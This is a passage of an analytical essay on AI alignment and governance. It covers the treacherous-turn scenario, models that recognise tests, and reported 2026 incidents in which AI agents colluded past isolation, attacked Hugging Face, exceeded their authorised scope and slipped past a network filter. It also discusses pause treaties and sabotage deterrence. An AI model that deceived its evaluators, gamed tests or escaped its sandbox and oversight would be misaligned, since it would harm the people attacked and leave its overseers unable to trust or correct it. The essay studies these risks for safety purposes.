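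Labelling some numbers in a program "probabilities" would not be enough to produce this attitude. If a certain signal always raises the numbers, the AI may end up pursuing the signal. The attitude also stops helping once the AI can predict everything its programmers would say, a point Yudkowsky called the "Bayesian Boundary". Their objections then tell it nothing new, so they no longer change its mind. He hoped that by then it would follow whatever corrections they would have made for good reasons. But it could do that only if it already had a sound idea of what a good reason is, which the programmers would have to supply while they could still change the AI. The design therefore makes an AI easy to correct early on but does not guarantee that it will behave well later.

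Yudkowsky thought programmers could add this design to any AI with explicitly stated goals. Modern neural networks don't have those, and MIRI holds that developers have no way to put a particular inner property into a network or verify that it is there. They can train a network to accept correction, but they can't tell whether it does so because it treats its goals as guesses or because accepting correction scored well during training.

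### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky also noticed that an AI's values need not mature as fast as its abilities. In his view, an AI could begin improving itself explosively once it had enough computing power and skill at rewriting its own code, however little its programmers had taught it about right and wrong. It might reach that point years too early. He proposed that it should then hold back its own growth until its moral education caught up, which he called a "controlled ascent".

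The simplest version is a counter. Suppose an AI normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself a day, and the programmers press a button each evening to confirm that they have looked it over. At 10,000 unchecked improvements, the program sends them an early alert. At 50,000, it stops improving itself but keeps running. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. The program checks the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

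Yudkowsky called this a makeshift safeguard. It would miss a small number of very large improvements. An AI that could read its own code might also mistake the counter for a bug and innocently remove it. A more advanced AI would therefore have to understand the reason for the delay and agree with it. It would need to believe that it is fallible, and that improving itself further without outside guidance could make it dangerous. It would then see further growth as undesirable until the programmers had caught up.

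He didn't expect to enjoy the wait, and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout. He also thought that an AI probably couldn't justify to itself a permanent delay, so a controlled ascent gives people time to finish their work, but not unlimited time. The modern equivalent might be a rule that training stops once the system's ability has risen by a set amount since people last examined it. Such a rule is easy to state and fairly easy to carry out, but the examination is difficult because people have to be able to tell whether the system is fit to continue.

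### The treacherous turn

Bostrom thought that careful testing could lead researchers to conclude that a dangerous AI is safe. In a passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill innocent people. Better software makes these accidents rarer, and the public learns that smarter AI is safer, which is true of trucks and drones. Researchers then build a general AI and test it in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no harm. It behaves well, and its behaviour improves as they make it more intelligent. By now whole industries and many careers depend on AI, and the people who predicted disaster have been wrong for years, so the researchers let it out, and it destroys them.

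Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. In its plainest form it goes as follows:

1. Training leaves an AI with a goal that its makers did not intend.
2. The AI becomes intelligent enough to understand that they would change it or keep it locked up if they knew.
3. It therefore cooperates, and as it gets smarter it cooperates more convincingly.
4. It becomes so strong that nobody could stop it, and cooperation no longer serves its goal.
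5. It acts on the goal it had all along.

A test can distinguish a trustworthy system from an untrustworthy one only if they behave differently in it. At the third step they don't, so even a thousand more tests of the same kind would raise confidence but add almost no evidence. Retraining the system until it passes can make this worse. It may remove the fault, but it may instead make the system better at passing. MIRI similarly argues that if developers read an AI's thoughts and reject every candidate whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may drive that reasoning to where they can't see it. It compares testing a weak system to giving someone power in a board game while he knows you are watching, to find out whether he would abuse real power.

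Some versions of the treacherous turn involve no long deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years the only way to do that is to give helpful answers and earn money, so it does both sincerely. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests could not have revealed this plan, because the AI had not yet thought of it. In another version, an AI doesn't mind being switched off because it expects its makers to build a successor with the same goal. An AI's willingness to be shut down is therefore weaker evidence of good values than it seems.

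The basic story requires an AI with a stable, long-term goal, an accurate understanding of its situation, and patience. Bostrom's passage shows that such an AI would be very hard to catch, but not how likely training is to produce one. The version with the electrodes requires only a goal that fits what the AI's makers want while the AI has few options.

### One attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general version of the problem that doesn't depend on deceit. They describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it could do both and so must never try. Steven Adler also explains this gap in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work the first time after it, because if they fail, nobody will be left to learn from the failure.

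Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this with launching a space probe. The engineers of Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, knew they could never repair it by hand, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so nobody could send another. An AI company that plans to retrain a superintelligence if anything goes wrong also relies on a means of correction that a mistake could disable, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a motive to disable it.

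The Mars Observer is his example of how little earlier testing can guarantee. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during its eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers understood the chemistry, and other probes had flown, but they had no way to reproduce the exact conditions of that journey on Earth.

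These examples show that a repair channel and good science are sometimes not enough, but they don't show how often. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that more careful testing on the ground would have found the Viking error. Many probes also arrive safely, because aerospace engineers are extremely cautious and know a great deal about how their machines work. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers lack that kind of knowledge about their own systems.

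### How much people can learn beforehand

Few critics deny that there may be a first dangerous attempt. Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a first dangerous attempt, because the bottle might contain poison. Nobody worries, since it almost certainly doesn't. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in conditions similar enough to teach them what they needed. The argument is frightening only if weak AIs differ too much from strong ones for people to learn enough from them.

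Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued about how strong his claim is. One quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had complained that Yudkowsky often moves from saying that people must succeed at the first critical attempt to saying that they can learn nothing before it. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he has always asked whether people will learn enough beforehand. That seems right, since being able to learn something doesn't guarantee learning enough, but neither side knows how to measure how much people will learn.

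Gradual progress should help, because people can learn something about each generation of AI from the one before. How much it helps depends on whether they can correct faults faster than new ones appear. One reader compared this to the German invasion of France in 1940, when the German divisions arrived one after another, but too quickly for France to build a better line of forts in between. Safety researchers could be in the same position if research makes ten years of progress in one year. And even if ability rises smoothly, there may be a definite point at which seizing power first becomes possible.

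*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* instead argues that the first dangerous system need not be the first use of the method that makes it safe. Engineers don't build a bridge a hundred times before they let people cross it, and physicists worked out that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere before they set one off. Both depend on a good theory of the materials, which alignment lacks. The nuclear case is also less comforting than it sounds. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions a reported risk of three in a million before the first test in 1945, but the paper it cites for the full calculation dates from 1946, the year after the test.

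Carlsmith also thinks that people might avoid some critical attempts. In the usual story, a single AI is strong enough to take over alone, which people can try to prevent by keeping power spread out and defences strong. This gets harder if the defences consist of other AIs, because those AIs might join the attack. Humans could lose control even without any agreement between the AIs, if many of them seized power separately within a few days, perhaps because a war had made everyone vulnerable. If the attempts came six months apart, people would have time to recover from each one. People therefore have more chances to learn in a world of many AIs, as long as the AIs don't all fail together.

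### Clumsy deceivers

*Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, gives the most optimistic account of the early stages. It distinguishes knowing about the world from being able to act in it. IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand, but it couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expects the ability to act to develop gradually, so the first AIs with bad goals will pursue them badly. For example, a medical AI that had somehow acquired the goal of giving people cancer would need to know how people react when a computer suddenly recommends tobacco and sunbeds. An early AI wouldn't know this, so it would reveal its goal and its makers would fix it. Agar thinks people will get many such second chances, much as parents do when raising children.

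Arithmetic supports part of this reply. Suppose a deceptive AI gives itself away once in 200 tasks, on average, and someone always notices. Its chance of getting through 1,000 tasks undetected is $0.995^{1000}$, or less than 1%. If it slips only once in 100,000 tasks, the chance is 99%. Long trials are therefore very good at catching clumsy deceivers but nearly useless against skilled ones. Their value depends on whether AIs start to deceive while they are still bad at it, and on whether people understand what they have caught. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post observed that an AI planning to take over would also have only one good attempt. But it could choose when to make that attempt, and catching one AI wouldn't necessarily stop later ones from trying.

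Agar is less convincing about the repairs. He expects programmers to "rewrite any offending lines of code", but a neural network has no such lines. Developers retrain it instead, without knowing exactly what they have changed. He also compares solving the control problem to making a better battery for electric cars, which nobody could do at the time but everybody reasonably expected to happen. Battery makers can measure a car's range by driving it until it stops, but nobody can safely measure how an AI would behave if it could take over. Developers' influence over an AI also differs from parents' influence over a child, because no child will grow up able to overrule the rest of humanity.

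Agar's stronger criticism is that showing people could not stop a superintelligence that wanted them dead does not show that they are likely to build one. Bostrom's thought experiments support the first claim, but Agar is right that they give no probability for the second. Evidence for that has to come from how training works and how trained systems behave.

### Whether good behaviour can be bad news

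Another objection is that the treacherous turn makes evidence irrelevant, because if a bad AI would behave well, no amount of good behaviour could show that any AI is safe. A harmful AI might already exist and be hiding. Taken this far, the argument would make it unreasonable to trust anything intelligent, including other people.

Bayes' rule shows where this goes too far. Let $D$ mean that a system is deceptive and $S$ that it is safe. After it passes a test, the probability that it is deceptive is

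$$P(D\mid \text{pass})=\frac{P(D)\,P(\text{pass}\mid D)}{P(D)\,P(\text{pass}\mid D)+P(S)\,P(\text{pass}\mid S)}$$

Suppose examiners think there is a 20% chance that a system is deceiving them, and safe systems pass their tests 95% of the time. If a clumsy deceiver would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 3%. If a skilled deceiver would pass 95% of the time, as a safe system does, a pass leaves it at 20%. A pass raises suspicion only if deceivers pass more often than safe systems, perhaps because they never make innocent mistakes. Even if deceivers pass 99% of the time, the chance rises only to about 21%.

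On this argument, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of safety as systems get better at telling what their examiners want, though it is evidence of danger only in unusual cases. The argument doesn't settle how likely a system was to have hidden goals in the first place. Somebody who thinks that training rarely produces them can accept everything Bostrom says about tests and still be fairly calm. Several readers of Yudkowsky's post took this view. One thought the deciding question was whether a misaligned system would usually be a schemer bent on power or more like a careless worker who cheats on tests, since people could recover from the carelessness.

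### Systems that recognise a test

Current systems can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, as MIRI describes it, researchers trained a model with secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, though badly, about when lying to its evaluators would help it get released. The experiment shows that a model can hide a goal, but because the researchers planted the instructions, it doesn't show how often ordinary training creates such a goal.

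*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. In o3, the rate of "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness in the reasoning, and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

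This is the best evidence so far that a good test score can overstate how well a system behaves elsewhere. A mature system would presumably recognise nearly every test, so its makers would learn very little from such scores. The finding doesn't show that o3 had a hidden plan, just as driving more carefully near a police car doesn't show that a driver is plotting something. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that when models try to harm their operators in experiments, nobody can tell how far the models are planning and how far they are playing the part of an AI in a story. They find this uncertainty worrying in itself, because it lets developers dismiss each warning as probably not real.

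### What happened in 2026

The clearest case outside the laboratory is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were apparently trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) states that OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

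The agents didn't wait until they were unstoppable, and their goal was close to what any training process that rewards scores might encourage, so this was not a treacherous turn. It looks more like cheating by a careless worker, but on a scale no careless worker could reach. It still suggests problems for stronger systems. The sandbox failed to contain the agents, and its owner took a week after the attack ended to work out what had happened. More than half of a large group took part, although Agar expected communities of AIs to restrain their unfriendly members. Copies of one model have similar faults, so they may be poor guards for each other. A mature ASI with sound values might never do this, but people would need evidence that it had those values, and an evaluation that its subjects can break out of is poor evidence.

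Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Because the configuration was at fault, the breaches are better evidence about the testers than about the models' goals. They also show that testing an immature system can already harm outsiders, though the harm in this case was survivable.

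Tests by the UK AI Security Institute give more direct evidence on whether behaviour improves with ability. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports the results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Two models can't establish a trend, and a weaker model may attempt such attacks and fail. But the result is the reverse of the pattern that reassured people in Bostrom's story.

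OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, September 2026). This supports the people who expect to learn from each generation. The fault appeared before release, and OpenAI took it seriously enough to give up a product launch, having already paused some training after earlier incidents. The model was evidently not hiding the fault, or not well enough. It will be harder to judge the model once OpenAI has retrained it and it passes the same tests, because a pass could mean either that the fault has been repaired or that the model has learned to recognise the tests.

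### Signs that would justify more trust

Signs that good behaviour will last are useful if a deceptive system, or one that has merely learned to do well on tests, would have trouble producing them. The most direct sign is that a system behaves the same whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. Developers can check this by comparing its test results with records of its ordinary work, and by seeing whether its conduct gets worse as signs of a test disappear. A gap like the one Apollo and OpenAI found would count against the system.

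Developers could also measure how well their detection methods work. One team would deliberately train faults into a model, as in the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, and another would try to find them without knowing what they were. If the second team found 19 out of 20, developers could estimate that a bad system would pass about one time in 20, so a clean result on a new model would be evidence that it has no such fault. Without this test, they would have to guess that rate when using Bayes' rule to interpret a clean result. The estimate would hold only for faults like the planted ones, and developers would need to repeat the test for each generation of models.

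A more demanding test is the kind of prediction that Yudkowsky and Soares expect of a mature field. Before training a new model, researchers would publish which faults they expect to shrink, which to grow and which new ones to appear. Correct predictions over several generations, including some unwelcome ones, would be much better evidence than good scores over the same period. As models become more capable, they should also show faults less often on tests that nobody has used for training.

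The system's attitude to correction also matters. In Yudkowsky's design, an AI that understood why its makers supervise it would point out changes in itself that they had missed. A system that regularly reported its own errors, even when doing so made it fail at its task, would show more than obedience, especially if it could easily have kept quiet.

None of this reproduces the situation of an AI that could take over and knows it. The remaining uncertainty is smaller if each increase in a system's power is modest and people can still reverse it. Carlsmith gives this as his reason for keeping any single AI from becoming strong enough to take over on its own. An AI that accepted the slow schedule a controlled ascent requires would give its makers some further evidence that its good behaviour will last, although a sufficiently patient deceiver would accept it too.

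## Stopping or slowing the work

It takes years to gather good evidence that a system will stay trustworthy, but AI companies release stronger models every few months. One response is to slow the companies down. Proposals range from a treaty that would ban large training runs everywhere to a letter that only asks governments to work out how they could slow AI if they had to.

### A halt by treaty

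MIRI's technical governance team has written the strictest detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council and could admit other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues think the halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others carry on, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

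The treaty would limit training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than $10^{22}$ | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods only |
| More than $10^{24}$ | Banned |

The upper limit is low enough that nobody would be allowed to train another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

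Inspectors would check all this by tracking chips, which are easier to find than software. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make them. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip), or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

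An H100 running at half its top speed does about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about a week to reach the treaty's lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. That is reasonable protection against small secret projects, but better algorithms would weaken it. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, in four years sixteen chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. A single discovery can also cause a sudden improvement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which is around two years of progress at the usual rate.

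This is why the treaty would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI, as well as research that would help people get round the inspections. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. I find this the least convincing part of the plan, because a researcher can have an idea at home and test it in a run too small to need approval.

 

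Scher and colleagues would lift the halt once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a cautious, internationally monitored project was ready to take over. They think this could take decades. MIRI thinks it could easily take several generations of researchers, and doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few people can tell a good proposal from a fatal one. If the worst faults appear only in strong systems, as MIRI argues, the halt also makes them harder to study, because researchers limited to weak systems will have to rely on theory.

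The plan is also getting harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues thought it would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but they wanted governments to act before anyone trained a model that could do much of AI research. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. AI already does a good deal of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed now might need those more intrusive controls.

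Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet and suggest starting with smaller steps. MIRI's first step would be an "off switch", for which governments would locate the hardware, move advanced work to a few monitored sites and agree on who can order a shutdown. Governments could build this without having decided to use it, and it would also help with smaller accidents.

### A ban with two conditions

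The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

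Counts of the signatures differ, and the lowest is probably just the oldest. One copy of the statement's website shows 71,390, the campaign group PauseAI gave more than 110,000 in March 2026, and a Future of Life Institute list showed 134,015 in June.

The second condition means that a superintelligence could be safe and still be banned because the public didn't want it. The statement doesn't specify how to measure consensus or public support, or who would enforce the ban. Banning a product is also difficult when nobody can recognise it until it exists. A company could truthfully say that it was training a better coding assistant and end up with something much more capable. A law would therefore need a limit that inspectors can check beforehand, such as the treaty's limit on training runs.

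Some politicians have begun proposing such laws. According to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar one in the United States. Supporters were still pressing Congress to act in late November, when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

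### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also delay each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence first, because the rival could dominate everyone else or lose control of the system, which could destroy them. They expect that a state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

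A state sabotaging a rival's project could begin by spying, then interfere secretly, for example by having an insider spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. If every government expects its rivals to sabotage such a project, none has much reason to pursue superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make this deterrence more stable by having states say clearly what would provoke an attack, and by building data centres far from cities.

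MAIM is attractive because it requires no trust and no signed agreement. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state relying on MAIM has to attack first, based on its spies' reports. From outside, a data centre used to train a superintelligence looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. If the last stage took only a few months, or came from better algorithms on existing chips, rivals might not notice in time. They might also panic over a harmless project and start a war between nuclear powers.

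Destroying a data centre might not achieve much either, because a trained model is a file, and its owners can keep copies elsewhere and run them on other chips. The best reply is that sabotage doesn't have to work every time to deter. A government that thinks it has a one-in-three chance of losing its biggest data centre may well prefer to negotiate. Deterrence probably works better as a way to enforce a treaty, since inspectors could give states information that spies can't. Scher and colleagues' treaty allows its members to disrupt a rogue project if sanctions fail.

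### Getting ready to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The blogger Zvi counted 1,224 signatures soon after it appeared (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and Diario TI found 1,386 on 6 October (*Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

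The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, which partly explains why so many people signed it. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

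Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026) describes its three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate their pace with each other, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step straight away, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, provided they could see everything and report it.

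If companies agreed to let effective compute grow threefold a year instead of tenfold, a thousandfold increase would take a little over six years instead of three. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, objects that slowing down does nothing about the danger at the end. That is true if people waste the extra three years, but too harsh if safety researchers use them well, since their work would have about twice as long to catch up. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute takes a milder view, welcoming the calls for pacing but saying that the situation is urgent and needs practical solutions.

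### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because a company that stops while others continue gives the world very little extra time. But it also means that Anthropic is no longer committed to pausing in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

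Both companies paused some work that summer, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) states that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using some riskier training environments for several weeks. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

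In late September, OpenAI decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, after an agent in training had slipped past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. By 19 November, Zvi's *AI #195* was discussing two new OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so the pause had not delayed new models for long. Anthropic had also released a new model and was about to go public.

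These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work without waiting for its rivals. But they were short and followed accidents, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. A pause to let alignment research catch up would have to last much longer and cost far more.

Governments have mostly relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee this monitoring, commission an independent outside assessment of their safety practices, and send both sets of reports to a board committee. These commitments do not limit how fast the companies may develop AI.

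The accord's most useful clause may be a promise to meet regularly and set safety standards. Amodei had warned that an agreement to slow down could break competition law unless the government issued a narrow waiver. Somebody has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow improvements to their products. The Center for AI Safety thinks the clause might work as the waiver Amodei wanted, but no court has tested that.

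About a month later, scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, wrote that voluntary promises weren't enough. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that they want a new body to set safety standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents. They also want companies to keep the most advanced models off outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, refused to sign because he thinks the recent incidents were mainly engineering mistakes.

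*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported a new channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The name overstates the agreement, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general and neither measure restricts development. Still, if a swarm of American agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Washington could use the incident channel to explain the accident before Beijing treated it as an attack.

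### Could an agreement hold?

The usual objection to an agreement is that somebody will cheat. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes how a race makes developers spend less on safety research and refuse to wait for tests. A country that fears losing the race has the same incentives.

How strong those incentives are depends on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it costs 100, and a catastrophe costs 1,000. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win. For simplicity, the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one country races or both do. These invented numbers give the following average results for one country:

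| What happens | 2% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries halt | 0 | 0 |
| It races while its rival halts | +78 | −120 |
| It halts while its rival races | −118 | −280 |
| Both countries race | −20 | −200 |

At 2%, the country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so an agreement would be very hard to keep. At 20%, it does better by halting, as long as its rival also halts. The better choice changes at about 9%. Above that, neither side wants to cheat, but each still needs to know that the other isn't racing.

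Ord argues for an agreement between the United States and China. He told Wiblin that people who dismiss the idea assume the dangers will stay abstract and controversial. If progress is gradual, he thinks more capable systems will make the threat visible, and both governments may then want a deal. He expects an immediate deal on self-improving AI to be harder than an eventual one not to build superintelligence. He also thinks the rival plan, to build superintelligence first and use it to disarm the other side, isn't viable. The events of 2026 support him a little, since talks began within months of the attack on Hugging Face. But Trump has also called claims about AI risk a "hoax", so a visible accident doesn't persuade everyone.

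Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly. He gives the example of the Cold War, when the Americans and Soviets wanted to reduce their bomber fleets but didn't trust each other, so they sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Countries could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in the same way, or build chips that report their location. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because chips are much easier to hide than bombers. Destroying 100,000 chips on each side is reassuring only if each side knows roughly how many the other has left.

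Secret projects are therefore a serious problem. The world has millions of advanced chips, so inspectors who found 99% of them could still miss tens of thousands. Ten thousand H100s could reach the treaty's upper limit in little more than a day, and complete a run 100 times larger in about four months. But a secret project would need a lot of electricity and many skilled people, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

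A treaty could also concentrate power. Governments would track researchers and watch data centres, and two of them would run the council. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This is a good answer if the alternative is a race to superintelligence, but it is less reassuring to someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, since the surveillance would start now.

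Ending a pause could also be dangerous. If spending on AI hardware and the computing power each dollar buys kept growing at their present rates, the chips bought each year would provide about 50 times as much computing power after three years. Companies could then start with a training run far larger than any before it, and people would lose the chance to learn from the steps in between. Ord acknowledges this danger and adds that many companies might end up just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it lifted.

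Part of his answer is a moratorium instead of a pause. A pause ends by default, but a moratorium continues until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Investors who don't know when, or whether, they will be allowed to use more chips have less reason to buy them. If the chips piled up anyway, governments could restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. He thinks a long moratorium might even get easier to keep as people got used to it.

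Ord also puts more hope in moral change than most people who write about AI. Many intellectuals around 1900 expected that people would breed better humans as soon as they knew how. Scientists now have much of that knowledge, but hardly anyone wants to use it, mainly because of a moral norm rather than laboratory inspections. A similar norm could make researchers ashamed to work on the most reckless kinds of AI. But it would have to overcome much stronger incentives, because companies expect to earn billions of dollars from AI and never expected that from cloning people.

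## Using limited early systems to make later ones safe

A pause gives researchers time to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, but they could need decades if they are allowed to study only weak systems. Several plans would use immature AI systems to get through the dangerous period sooner. A developer might use an early system for one task that stops everyone else from building an unsafe ASI, or have early systems do the safety research for their successors. It might also be possible to get superhuman work from many limited systems without ever building a mature one.

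### One decisive task

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that a developer gains little by building an AI that is safe only because it is weak, since somebody else will build a dangerous one later. He expects that two years after the leader has an AI that could destroy the world, five others will have one too. He concludes that the leader has to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a task large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unsafe one. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

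Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site about alignment, reserves the term for acts that would make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer wouldn't count, because the danger from AI would be the same afterwards. Using an AI to copy fifty human researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal would count. The researchers would still have to solve alignment, but they would have 27 years to work on it for each day that passed outside the computers.

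A pivotal act is attractive because the AI has to do only one thing safely. It doesn't need to know what humanity would want after long reflection. Yudkowsky's standard for success is also low, since he would accept a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He still thinks developers are not on course to meet it, because he sees no act that is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. He argues that if a weak AI could stop every rival, people could probably do it now without one. People also can't fully check a plan that they could not have found themselves.

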